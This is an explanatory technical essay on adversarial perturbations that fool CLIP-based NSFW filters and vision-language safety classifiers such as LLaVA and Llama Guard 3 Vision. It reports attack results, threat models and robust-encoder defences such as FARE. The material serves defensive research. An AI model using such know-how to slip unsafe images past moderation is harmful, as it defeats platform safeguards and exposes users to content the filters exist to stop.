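The fixed rule gives the stronger evidence. All images of one class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from their visible content would have been wrong on nearly every test photograph. The trained network was right on 43.7% of them, so it must have learned from the perturbations, which therefore contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

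CLIP's training leaves plenty of room for such features, because it rewards any clue that helps match an image with its text, even a pattern too faint to see. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* suggests that people may miss these patterns because their eyesight is less acute, or because they cannot grasp fine detail spread over a whole image. <br>

### What an embedding looks like as an image

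Feature inversion shows what CLIP's encoder responds to. Croce and colleagues started with a nearly uniform grey image and adjusted its pixels until its embedding almost matched that of a photograph. The finished images looked like noise when they used ordinary CLIP, but showed recognisable subjects, colours and even small text when they used versions trained to resist perturbations.

They did this for 100 photographs from MS-COCO and measured how similar each reconstruction was to its original, using several encoders:

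| Encoder measuring the similarity | Reconstructions made with ordinary CLIP | Reconstructions made with robust CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Robust CLIP | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| DINO, an encoder trained without text | 0.07 | 0.43 |

Ordinary CLIP gave the noise and the photograph almost identical embeddings. Their similarity was only 0.34 with robust CLIP and almost zero with DINO, which, like ordinary CLIP, is not robust. A second robust version of CLIP gave the noise a similarity of 0.64, but cosine values aren't directly comparable between encoders, and the same version gave the recognisable images 0.96.

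The encoder reduces 150,528 pixel values to 640 numbers, so many different images must have nearly the same embedding. This compression alone cannot explain the noise, because the robust version also produces 640 numbers and its reconstructions were recognisable. The difference must come from what the two encoders learned to respond to.

Feature inversion shows how different two images with matching embeddings can look. It does not keep the image within 8/255 of a real photograph, so it does not show how easily an attacker can get from one to the other. It also does not show that the noise contains useful patterns in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. The result is still worrying for a filter, because a detector that uses only CLIP's embedding would almost certainly treat the noise and the photograph alike.

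### Rival explanations

Researchers still disagree about the underlying cause, and the linear argument has met two objections. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) cites experiments in which linear classifiers were not always vulnerable, so having many inputs cannot be enough to cause the problem. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks' outputs change between an image and its adversarial version. If the linear argument held exactly, the output would change along a straight line, but it bent more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one. This refutes the claim that networks are linear around each image, although the output can bend often and still move steadily in one direction, so small changes can still add up.

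The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a geometric explanation, comparing a linear classifier's boundary with the true boundary between two classes. If the angle between them is large, a small change can move an image across the classifier's boundary even when the image is far from the true one. A classifier with a badly tilted boundary can still be accurate on ordinary images if the tilt is in directions in which those images hardly vary.

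Others accept that non-robust features exist but doubt that they explain everything, and Ilyas and colleagues also allow for other causes. Crawford and colleagues tried to separate perturbations that use real patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit quirks of a single network. They trained four more copies of the network under attack from different random starts and checked whether the perturbations also affected the copies. About 40% of the successful perturbations had hardly any effect on the copies at a budget of 3/255, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. When they made perturbations that did not affect the copies and trained a new network on the results, its accuracy was 11.3% or lower, about what guessing would give. So such bugs exist, but at the budget that Croce and colleagues used against NSFW detectors, nearly all successful attacks on this network used patterns that the copies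 had also learned.

Researchers also disagree about what happens when non-robust features are removed. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that mainly contained features used by a robust network, and found that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy under attack rose from 3.7% to 42.2% at 3/255 but was only 2.0% at 8/255, where the robust network itself had 61.6%. According to Crawford and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took this gap as evidence that robust features alone are not enough. They attribute it instead to the new network finding non-robust features again in the cleaned images. That fits *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), which argues that many non-robust features are entangled with visible ones. Such entanglement would make them hard to remove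 from a dataset.

The most recent explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, a reading of feature $j$ gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because few features are active in any one image. But suppose 200 harmless features each have an overlap of −0.04 with the direction for nudity. Strengthening each by 0.1 lowers the reading for nudity by $200 \times 0.1 \times 0.04 = 0.8$, although the nudity feature itself has not changed.

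Stevinson and colleagues tested this idea in small artificial networks where they could calculate the best perturbation from the features' directions. The perturbations that an attack found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated ones, while random perturbations had about 0. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think it may be the main cause of this vulnerability. In their artificial networks, more superposition generally made a network easier to attack, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they found indirect signs that this training reduced superposition, but they could not test whether more superposition made the classifier easier to attack.

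These explanations are largely compatible. The linear argument describes how small changes add up, non-robust features explain why training produces the sensitivity, and superposition describes how a network might store those features. The evidence for non-robust features seems strongest to me, because a network trained on apparently mislabelled images still classified ordinary ones correctly, which is hard to explain without such features. But all these experiments used general image classifiers or artificial networks, so we don't know how much each cause contributes in an NSFW detector.

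### What the attacker has to know

Researchers distinguish three cases by how much of the detector the attacker knows:

| Case | What the attacker knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | the whole detector | LAION's detector, whose encoder and head are both public |
| Grey-box | only part of it, such as the encoder | a platform's secret head on top of public CLIP |
| Black-box | only its outputs | a commercial model such as GPT-4V |

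Calculating a gradient requires access to the network's weights, which aren't public for GPT-4V. Qu and colleagues therefore left GPT-4V out of their attack tests, so their results don't show whether it is robust.

Embedding filters are especially exposed in the grey-box case. Their verdict has the form $h(\phi(x))$, where the rule $h$ may be a head, a set of concepts or a reference pool. If an attacker moves an unsafe image's embedding among those of ordinary safe images, nearly any reasonable rule will pass it, so the attacker does not need to know which rule the platform uses. Keeping the head, the threshold or the reference pool secret therefore protects much less than it seems to. A better head does not solve the problem either, because its only input is still the embedding.

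Croce and colleagues consider this case realistic because public encoders such as CLIP are widely used, while the reference images usually stay private. In their tests, an attacker who knew only the encoder could reverse most of the verdicts that LAION's detector gave on unsafe images. The attack was even stronger when the attacker also knew the head, probably because the attacker could then aim for the nearest point on the boundary rather than for safe images in general.

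Many detectors also share an encoder. Of the five conventional detectors that Qu and colleagues tested, all but NudeNet use CLIP. One perturbation of the embedding could mislead several of them at once, so combining them protects less than combining detectors with independent errors. In a dataset pipeline, any search or duplicate check that reuses the altered image's embedding could also return wrong results.

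A private encoder would make the attacker's work harder, but perturbations often transfer between separately trained networks. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this transfer to the non-robust features that networks learn from similar data. They found that perturbations transferred most often to the types of network that learned best from the apparently mislabelled images. In the artificial networks that Stevinson and colleagues studied, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangement of features became more similar across networks. An encoder trained on much the same web images as CLIP may therefore share some of its weaknesses.

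Avoiding CLIP does not make a detector robust either. Of the seven detectors that Qu and colleagues attacked, NudeNet, which does not use CLIP, had the lowest average accuracy under perturbation. Ordinary image networks are also sensitive to small changes, and a shared encoder mainly makes attacks easier to reuse.

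## How much accuracy detectors lose under attack

In one test by Croce and colleagues, LAION's detector flagged 99.6% of unaltered unsafe images. It flagged 28.2% after an attack by someone who knew only its encoder, and none after an attack by someone who knew the whole detector. Neither attack changed any pixel value by more than 8/255. Researchers call the first figure clean accuracy and the other two robust accuracy. Robust accuracy depends on how much the attacker may change the image, called the perturbation budget, and on what the attacker knows. Qu and colleagues measured the robust accuracy of seven detectors with a budget about a third as large, and it also fell to almost zero for the five that were not vision-language models.

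### Detection by the nearest labelled image

Croce and colleagues first tested their nearest-image detector on 1,000 images, using 500 other images in each of its three classes as references. Their attacker knew the encoder but not the reference images. The attack moved the embedding of each unsafe image towards those of a few safe images from outside the reference pool.

| Encoder | Unsafe images recognised, no attack | Recognised under attack | Labelled safe under attack |
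|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ConvNeXt-B) | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.0% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 92.6% | 4.0% | 88.4% |
| DINO | 86.8% | 12.7% | 77.1% |
| DreamSim, three encoders | 95.6% | 5.4% | 84.0% |

With so few test images, the sampling error could be 4 or 5 percentage points, which is small compared with a fall of almost 90 points.

The buffer class for uncertain cases worked well on unaltered images. The first CLIP detector labelled only 0.2% of the unsafe images safe, put 8.2% in the buffer, and caught the rest. If a moderator had reviewed everything in the buffer, 99.8% of the unsafe images would have been stopped or reviewed. Under attack, that share fell to 11.0%, because the detector labelled most of the altered images safe instead of putting them in the buffer. Human review of uncertain cases therefore gives little protection against this attack.

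DreamSim joins the embeddings of three encoders and was tuned on people's judgements of which pictures look alike. It had the highest clean accuracy in the table, but under attack it did hardly better than a single CLIP encoder. An attacker who knows all three encoders can calculate one perturbation that works against them all, so adding more ordinary encoders is not a defence in itself. DINO did slightly better under attack, but still labelled more than three quarters of the altered images safe.

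### LAION's detector

Without the buffer class, the results can be compared directly with those of LAION's detector:

| Detector | What the attacker knew | Unsafe images flagged | Safe images passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | no attack | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| LAION's detector | the encoder | 28.2% | 13.1% |
| LAION's detector | everything | 0% | 0% |
| Nearest image, ordinary CLIP | no attack | 99.4% | 95.4% |
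| Nearest image, ordinary CLIP | the encoder | 4.2% | 0.0% |

Out of 1,000 unsafe images like these, LAION's detector would miss 4 without an attack, 718 if the attacker knew only the encoder, and all 1,000 if the attacker also knew the head. The last figure applies to anyone who uses the published detector unchanged. Based on this test, a company that used the same encoder but kept its own head private would still catch about 28% of the attacked images.

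When the attacker knew only the encoder, LAION's detector still classified more images correctly than the nearest-image method. This doesn't show that a trained head is safer than a pool of reference images, because the two detectors used different encoders and the attack suited the nearest-image method. An embedding that moves towards safe images in general will usually end up nearest to a safe reference. The trained head's boundary is different, so some altered images stayed on the unsafe side.

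The accuracy on the unaltered images also shows how easy these test images were to classify. Croce and colleagues' attack therefore reversed the classification of mostly clear cases, and borderline images like many of those in UnsafeBench would probably need smaller changes to be misclassified.

### Safe images flagged as unsafe

The attack can also make detectors reject safe images. When Croce and colleagues moved the embeddings of safe images towards those of unsafe ones, LAION's detector passed 13.1% of them instead of 98.2%. The share passed by the nearest-image detector with three classes fell from 89.4% to 1.0%, and it classified 89.2% of the altered safe images as unsafe.

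Croce and colleagues consider the first direction more worrying because it lets unsafe images through, but false positives can also do harm. On a platform that removes flagged images automatically, someone could post altered copies of harmless pictures to get the people who share them blocked or to overwhelm the moderators. The damage would be smaller when filtering a dataset, since builders already accept the loss of many safe images, and photographers who don't want their work used for training might want it flagged.

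### Guns and landmarks

The weakness extends beyond nudity. As a proof of concept, Croce and colleagues ran a second experiment on filtering gun pictures from ImageNet. The unsafe images came from its three gun classes, and the safe ones from ten other classes, such as koalas, fire engines and desktop computers. The reference pool consisted of 1,000 Flickr photographs, half showing guns and half showing animals and everyday objects.

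Ordinary CLIP recognised 99.1% of the gun pictures without an attack and 9.9% with one, again at 8/255. DINO fell from 99.0% to 20.5%, and DreamSim from 98.2% to 19.5%. The reference images and the images to be filtered came from different sources, which makes this test more like real filtering in that respect. The difference in sources may be why CLIP wrongly removed 16.4% of the safe pictures before any attack, compared with 4.6% in the two-class NSFW test.

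Image search fails in the same way under a perturbation half as large. Croce and colleagues used photographs of buildings in Oxford and Paris to search for other pictures of the same landmarks, and scored the results by mean average precision, which is 100 when all the right pictures come first. With ordinary CLIP, a perturbation of 4/255 lowered the score from 44.7 to 0.9 for Oxford and from 74.6 to 2.4 for Paris. The attack only had to move the embedding away from its original position, not towards a particular target.

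### Seven detectors at a smaller budget

Qu and colleagues limited the change in each pixel value to 0.01 of the pixel range, or about 2.5 on the 0–255 scale. For each detector, they drew three samples of 500 images that it had classified correctly and altered them with random noise and three attacks. FGSM, the simplest attack, calculates the gradient once and changes every pixel value in the direction that raises the loss. PGD takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one, so it can adjust as the gradient changes. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the detector's verdict.

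These are the shares of verdicts on web images that stayed correct:

| Detector | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 1.000 | 0.497 | 0.002 | 0.170 |
| MultiHeaded | 1.000 | 0.707 | 0.001 | 0.321 |
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.000 | 0.047 |
| LAION's detector | 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.001 | 0.423 |
| NudeNet | 1.000 | 0.105 | 0.000 | 0.092 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.995 | 0.621 | 0.472 | 0.163 |
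| LLaVA | 0.945 | 0.784 | 0.712 | 0.458 |

PGD reversed nearly every classification made by the five conventional detectors, while random noise within the same perturbation limit did not change them. On AI-generated images, at most 0.3% of each detector's correct classifications remained correct under PGD.

Qu and colleagues average each row, which gives 0.507 for LAION's detector and 0.299 for NudeNet. They conclude from these averages that detectors built on large pretrained models are more robust than a small network trained from scratch. But the average is a poor measure of security, because an attacker would choose whichever attack works best. Under PGD, LAION's detector kept 0.1% of its verdicts and NudeNet kept none. The average also includes random noise, which isn't an attack. The averages show that CLIP-based detectors resisted the weaker attacks better, but that would matter only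 if attackers were limited to those attacks.

### How far the two studies agree

The two studies can be compared directly on LAION's detector, where their results agree. With full knowledge of the detector, Croce and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% at a budget of 8/255, and Qu and colleagues reduced it to 0.1% at 0.01, about a third of that budget. A fully informed attacker therefore needed much less than 8/255. Neither study used the smaller budget to test an attacker who knew only the encoder, so accuracy under that attack could be considerably higher than 28.2% at 0.01.

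Croce and colleagues also found that attacks at 2/255 reduced ordinary CLIP's accuracy at naming the objects in ImageNet photographs from 71.8% to 0.0%, which suggests that small changes to an image can mislead the encoder. That task is easier to disrupt than NSFW detection because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and any wrong one counts as a success for the attacker, whereas a two-class detector fails only if the image crosses one particular boundary.

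The studies differ in both their budgets and which images they count. Croce and colleagues divide by all the test images, including those the detector got wrong before the attack. Qu and colleagues count only the images the detector first judged correctly, so every detector starts at 100%. The choice hardly matters for LAION's detector in Croce and colleagues' test, because 28.2% of all unsafe images is 28.3% of those it had flagged. It matters more on UnsafeBench, which is much harder. A detector that classified 75% of its images correctly before the attack, and still classified 71% of those correctly under attack, would be right on only about 53% of all images, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

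Qu and colleagues also pool safe and unsafe images, so we can't tell from their figures whether a detector mostly missed unsafe images or mostly raised false alarms. This makes no difference for the conventional detectors, because nearly every classification changed for both safe and unsafe images. For LLaVA, it could matter a good deal to a platform that cares mainly about missed unsafe images.

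### LLaVA's apparent robustness

In tests by Qu and colleagues, LLaVA kept 71.2% of its correct verdicts on web images and 58.7% on AI-generated images under PGD. Under DeepFool with the same budget, it kept only 45.8% and 46.9%. They conclude that VLMs are more resilient than conventional detectors, but the DeepFool results are a reason to doubt the size of this advantage.

Robust accuracy refers to the worst perturbation within the budget, so the lowest result of any attack is an upper limit. LLaVA's robust accuracy on web images is therefore at most about 46%. It may be lower still, because an image counts as robust only if it withstands every attack, and different attacks can succeed on different images. If PGD and DeepFool had misled LLaVA on entirely separate images as far as possible, only 17% would have withstood both:

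$$0.712 + 0.458 - 1 = 0.17 .$$

The table doesn't show how much the failures overlapped, so the share that withstood both could be anywhere from 17% to 46%.

The results also suggest that PGD did not work properly on LLaVA. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists signs that an attack is stuck and that the measured robustness is too high. One sign is that a one-step attack does better than a many-step one. LLaVA nearly shows this sign. Going from one step to many lowered its accuracy only from 78.4% to 71.2%, while the same change took LAION's detector from 60.3% to 0.1%. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds that a truly robust model should not lose much accuracy when a stronger attack replaces a weaker one. LLaVA lost 25 points when DeepFool replaced PGD, although DeepFool was the weaker attack against all five conventional detectors.

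A likely cause is the way Qu and colleagues had to attack the VLMs. An attack can directly change the score that a conventional detector returns, but LLaVA returns a sentence, which a second model has to classify. The attack pushed LLaVA towards a chosen reply, such as "unsafe", and succeeded only if this reversed the second model's classification. A perturbation could change the reply a great deal without reversing the classification.

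LLaVA showed almost no robustness in tests on other tasks. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) attacked it with a stronger combination of methods at 2/255, slightly below Qu and colleagues' budget. Its average accuracy on three sets of questions about images fell from 57.8% to 1.5%, and to zero at 8/255. *Robust CLIP* (2024), an earlier paper by the four researchers who developed the NSFW attacks, calls ordinary CLIP "completely non-robust" as the encoder of LLaVA-1.5, the version that Qu and colleagues used. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also reports that LLaVA with ordinary CLIP "almost completely fails" at 8/255.

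Answers to open questions, like classifications into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, are easier to disrupt than a choice between safe and unsafe, so these results don't measure LLaVA's accuracy as a safety classifier. But they show that small perturbations badly distort the embeddings LLaVA receives from its encoder. It would be surprising if safety verdicts based on the same embeddings were largely unaffected, and 71% almost certainly overstates LLaVA's robustness.

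A model built for moderation gives some idea of what a direct test would find. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, describe a VLM from Meta that checks conversations containing images, and report their own attacks on it. They used 100 harmful conversations and altered only the images:

| Budget | Harmful prompts judged safe | Harmful responses judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21% | 6% |
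| 8/255 | 70% | 22% |
| No limit | 82% | 27% |

In the first column the model judges the user's image and text together, and in the second it judges a chatbot's answer. When judging answers, the model relied mainly on their text, which the attacker could not change by altering the image, so the attack was much less effective. Text is probably also why the model still caught 18% of the harmful prompts when the attacker could replace the image completely. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* treats an unlimited attack that doesn't always succeed as a sign that the attack was weak, but this assumes that the attacker controls the whole input. An image filter has no accompanying text to use, so it can't rely on the protection seen in the second column.

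Qu and colleagues report much higher figures for the version of LLaVA that they trained to follow a written policy. On images from UnsafeBench, it kept 92.6% of its correct verdicts under PGD and 93.6% under DeepFool. On a separate set of AI-generated images, it kept about 88% under either attack. The training images were not perturbed. Training may have made the model more confident, which would put its verdicts further from the decision boundary, or it may only have made the gradients harder for these attacks to use. Tests with the same attacks probably overstated the original LLaVA's robustness, so the improvement needs to be confirmed with stronger ones.

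The two VLMs that Qu and colleagues attacked are now several generations old, but later systems also make errors on altered images. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) found such errors in three commercial moderation services, and *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found them in VLM guardrails.

### From the laboratory to a real filter

Croce and colleagues applied their perturbations to images that were already 224 by 224 pixels, the size that the encoder receives. A picture on the web is usually larger, and a website may compress it before a crawler downloads it. The filter then shrinks and crops it. Each step changes pixel values, often by about as much as the perturbation does, and could weaken or destroy the perturbation's effect. The reported losses therefore apply to an attacker who controls the encoder's exact input. The experiments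 on LAION's detector don't show whether perturbations survive compression and resizing.

In a dataset pipeline, an altered image would also have to pass other checks, such as LAION's comparison of image and caption. A perturbation that moves an image's embedding towards unrelated safe pictures might make the image match its caption too poorly to pass, and the pipeline would then drop the pair. Neither study tested a complete pipeline. LAION's file hashes would not help, because they only show whether an image has changed since LAION recorded its hash.

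Croce and colleagues warn that malicious actors could use such attacks to get NSFW images into future versions of a dataset, but neither they nor Qu and colleagues report a case in a real dataset. A successful case would be hard to recognise, because to an auditor the image would look like an ordinary picture that the detector had missed.

Large-scale manipulation of a dataset is less likely than evasion of an upload check because it takes many more images. About 176 million images in LAION-5B count as NSFW by LAION's stricter threshold. If the detector missed 0.4% of them, the rate in Croce and colleagues' test, about 700,000 would get through without any attack. To double that number, an attacker who knew only the encoder would have to get about a million altered images into the crawl, even if every perturbation survived processing. On a platform that checks single uploads, one altered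 image that passes is a failure, even if the detector does well on average.

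## Robust encoders and other defences

Croce and colleagues made their nearest-image detector much more robust to attack by replacing only its encoder. The share of unsafe images it detected under attack rose from 4.2% with ordinary CLIP to 75.0% with a version of CLIP trained to resist perturbations. The new encoder is less accurate on many other tasks, and it protects only against small changes to pixel values.

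### Training on the worst perturbation

Adversarial training teaches a network with images that an attack has altered to mislead it. If $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big).$$

The inner maximisation is an attack, which looks for the perturbation of each training image that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss on the perturbed images. In practice the two alternate:

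1. Take a batch of images and, with the network as it is now, approximate the worst perturbation of each one in several small gradient steps.
2. Adjust the network so that its loss on the perturbed images falls.
3. Take the next batch and run the attack again, because the old perturbations may no longer mislead the changed network.

*Robust CLIP* uses ten attack steps per training image, so each image needs about eleven passes through the network instead of one. The total compute is still small because the method starts from a finished CLIP model and goes through ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs only twice. That comes to about 28 million passes, or 0.2% of the 12.8 billion in CLIP's original training.

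### TeCoA and FARE

TeCoA was the first method to make CLIP robust in this way, according to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026). It is supervised, which means that it needs class labels. Let $t_k$ be a short text naming ImageNet's class $k$, let $\psi$ be CLIP's text encoder, and let $s_k(x) = \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k))$. For an image of class $y$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ -\log \frac{e^{s_y(x+\delta)}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(x+\delta)}}.$$

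It is low when the perturbed image still lies closest to the text for its own class.

FARE uses no labels or text. It compares the new encoder $\phi$ with a frozen copy of the original, $\phi_{\text{orig}}$:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

The new encoder must give the perturbed image nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered one. The perturbation can be zero, so a low loss also keeps the new embeddings of unaltered images close to the original ones.

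*Robust CLIP* identifies two weaknesses of TeCoA. The first is that its loss depends only on the 1,000 class texts, so training can distort any distinction those texts don't capture. For example, ImageNet has a class for bikinis but none for nudity, so TeCoA does little to keep the two apart. The second is that cosine similarity ignores length, so training can stretch or shrink embeddings arbitrarily. This harms VLMs that use the raw vectors, but it can't affect a nearest-image detector that compares only directions. FARE's advantage in NSFW detection therefore probably comes from preserving distinctions that ImageNet's labels don't cover.

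A theorem in the same paper links FARE's loss to cosine similarities. For any text embedding $v$,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x), v) - \cos(\phi_{\text{orig}}(x), v)\big| \le \frac{2\,\|\phi(x) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2}.$$

If the original embedding has length 10 and the new one lies 0.5 away from it, the similarity to any text can change by at most 0.1. A change of that size would be harmless for many uses, but not for Stable Diffusion's checker, whose thresholds all lie between 0.18 and 0.22. Anyone who used a robust encoder in that checker would have to recalibrate the thresholds.

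The paper also measured how far the embeddings of 500 ImageNet photographs moved from their original positions. These are the average squared distances for encoders trained and attacked at 4/255:

| | Ordinary CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 0 | 292.7 | 47.6 |
| Image under attack | 903.8 | 335.0 | 81.9 |

TeCoA's training moves the embeddings far from CLIP's originals, though an attack then moves them little further. FARE keeps both shifts small. This suggests a simple repair for LAION's detector, which is to keep its trained head and replace the encoder with the FARE version of the same CLIP model. Neither paper reports testing this, and a head fitted to the original embeddings might be less accurate after even small shifts.

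### Robust CLIP as an NSFW detector

Croce and colleagues trained their robust encoders at 4/255 and tested them at 8/255, with an attacker who knew the encoder but not the reference images. These are the results with three classes, including the buffer for uncertain cases:

| Encoder | Unsafe recognised, no attack | Unsafe recognised under attack | Unsafe labelled safe under attack | Safe passed, no attack |
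|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.0% | 89.4% |
| CLIP with FARE | 92.2% | 75.0% | 18.6% | 88.6% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 79.0% | 70.4% | 8.2% | 74.2% |
| DINO with FARE | 84.4% | 67.1% | 26.9% | 80.2% |

FARE made the detector robust with almost no loss of performance on unaltered images. If moderators reviewed everything in the buffer class, 81.4% of the attacked unsafe images would be stopped or reviewed, compared with 11.0% for ordinary CLIP.

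TeCoA labelled even fewer attacked images safe, but it was a worse detector overall. It correctly labelled only 74.2% of safe images, and it labelled 9.8% of unaltered unsafe images safe, compared with 1.2% for FARE. TeCoA's results also varied greatly between encoders. With a different CLIP architecture, ViT-B/16, it recognised 32.2% of unaltered unsafe images, compared with 94.8% for FARE.

The TeCoA results also show a weakness in the attack. With ViT-B/16, the detector recognised more unsafe images under attack (36.8%) than without one, so the attack exposed some images that the detector would otherwise have missed. The attack moves each embedding towards the average of 16 safe images, which is not always the easiest way to change the classification. The figures for attacked images are therefore upper limits on the detection rate under attack, and a better attack might lower the 75.0%.

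Some checks suggest that much of the robustness is real. Croce and colleagues ran them on another task, judging which of two pictures is more similar to a third. Raising the number of attack steps from 100 to 1,000 did not lower the FARE encoder's score at 4/255. An attack that uses no gradients found no further errors. Large enough perturbations lowered the TeCoA version's score to zero, as they should if the attack works properly.

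In the test on gun pictures, the detector with FARE recognised 98.0% without an attack and 92.4% with one, while the detector with ordinary CLIP fell to 9.9% under attack. This result may somewhat overstate FARE's robustness, because the pictures came from the ImageNet training set and FARE was fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the encoder had probably seen many of them in perturbed form. Still, TeCoA had also learned from their class labels and did slightly worse, at 87.4%.

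### Combining two detectors

Croce and colleagues also compared the robust detector with LAION's, using two classes, and tested a combination that flags an image if either detector does:

| Detector | Unsafe flagged, no attack | Unsafe flagged under attack | Safe passed, no attack | Safe passed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's | 99.6% | 28.2% | 98.2% | 13.1% |
| Nearest image with FARE | 98.4% | 82.8% | 92.2% | 56.4% |
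| Either of the two | 99.8% | 91.0% | 89.6% | 9.3% |

On unaltered images, the robust detector alone misses 1.6% of unsafe images, compared with 0.4% for LAION's detector, so replacing LAION's detector with it would be a mistake where attacks are rare. Combining the two avoids these extra misses but removes more safe images. At these rates, in a million web images of which 3% are NSFW, the combination would miss 60 fewer unsafe images than LAION's detector alone and remove about 83,000 more safe ones. That is not worthwhile for a dataset builder unless attacks are a real concern, though DataComp accepted a similar loss of safe images when it chose a threshold that flagged 14.4% of its sample.

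The 91.0% comes from attacking the two detectors separately. An unsafe image counted as missed only if one altered copy evaded LAION's detector and another evaded the robust one. A real attacker has to evade both with a single copy, which is harder, so Croce and colleagues call the figure a lower bound. That bound holds only for attackers with no more knowledge and no better method than the attacker in this test. An attacker who also knew LAION's head could evade LAION's detector every time, and the same calculation would then give the combination 82.8%, no better than the robust detector alone.

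Combining the detectors makes the opposite attack easier, because an attacker can get a safe image flagged by fooling either one. Only 9.3% of attacked safe images passed, fewer than with either detector alone. A platform that automatically punishes users for flagged uploads should therefore not rely on this combination without human review.

An attack prepared against ordinary CLIP, by someone who doesn't know that the target uses a robust encoder, may have very little effect. *Robust CLIP* tested images perturbed against one VLM on a second VLM. When both models used ordinary CLIP, the quality score of the second model's captions fell to 25.5. When the second model used the FARE encoder instead, its score was 108.8, close to normal.

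### What robustness costs

The robust encoder's good results on unaltered NSFW images do not carry over to every task. Croce and colleagues report these accuracies for the architecture they used in their main NSFW tests:

| Test | Ordinary CLIP | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no attack | 71.8% | 62.6% | 67.1% |
| ImageNet, attack at 4/255 | 0.0% | 23.4% | 35.3% |
| 13 other datasets, no attack | 71.6% | 60.2% | 56.2% |
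| Choosing the more similar of two pictures | 87.2% | 90.6% | 92.3% |

TeCoA does better on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on, while FARE does better on unaltered images from the other datasets. The last row is an exception to the usual drop in performance, since both robust encoders match human judgements of similarity more often than ordinary CLIP does. Croce and colleagues suspect that the training suppresses patterns people can't see and makes the encoder rely more on shapes and subjects. That would also help explain why a nearest-image detector loses so little performance.

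Some datasets lose much more accuracy than the average. With the larger ViT-L/14 model in *Robust CLIP*, FARE lowered accuracy on satellite images from 62.6% to 18.3%, but on pets only from 93.2% to 87.1%. Training against smaller perturbations reduces the loss. Average accuracy on 13 datasets fell from 73.1% to 67.0% with training at 2/255 and to 61.1% with training at 4/255. Under attack at 4/255, however, the encoder trained at 2/255 was right only 20.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the one trained at 4/255.

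A dataset builder can avoid most of the loss by using the robust encoder only for the safety filter and ordinary CLIP for captions and search. This gives up much of the computation that embedding filters save, because the robust filter can't use the stored embeddings and every image must be encoded again. For a collection the size of LAION-5B, an encoder as large as ViT-L/14 would take roughly another week on 32 graphics processors.

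### Newer robust encoders

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used adversarial training from the start instead of adding it to a finished model. Their encoder, ΔCLIP, learned to match perturbed web images with the right captions. Its ImageNet accuracy was 74.8% without an attack and 60.0% under attacks with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Under the same limit, the ViT-L/14 encoders trained with FARE and TeCoA reached 35.4% and 42.5%, and an ordinary CLIP model fell from 76.6% to zero.

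The comparison isn't quite fair, because ΔCLIP is a larger model and uses larger images. Adversarial training also often adds five to ten times the computation of ordinary training. ΔCLIP's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs was close to that of ordinary CLIP. On a set of photographs chosen because they are hard to classify, it scored 46.1%, well below the 77.5% of OpenAI's CLIP but about the same as an ordinary model trained on LAION-400M.

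ΔCLIP looks like the most promising basis for a robust filter, but its scores for recognising objects don't show how well it would detect nudity. Its training images came from DataComp, which had already filtered out most explicit pictures. It may therefore have learned less about such images than a model trained on unfiltered data, which would need to be checked by testing it on NSFW images.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) used web data with fewer resources, and made CLIP more robust than earlier methods by fine-tuning it on perturbed web images with their real texts. Applying the same kind of loss to ImageNet brought no improvement. With 100,000 pairs, a ViT-B/16 model averaged 56.1% without an attack and 33.6% under attack at a budget of 1/255 over 14 datasets. The FARE version of that architecture averaged 39.2% at the larger budget of 2/255, but it started from a different training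 run and was tested on a different selection of datasets, so the newer method isn't clearly ahead.

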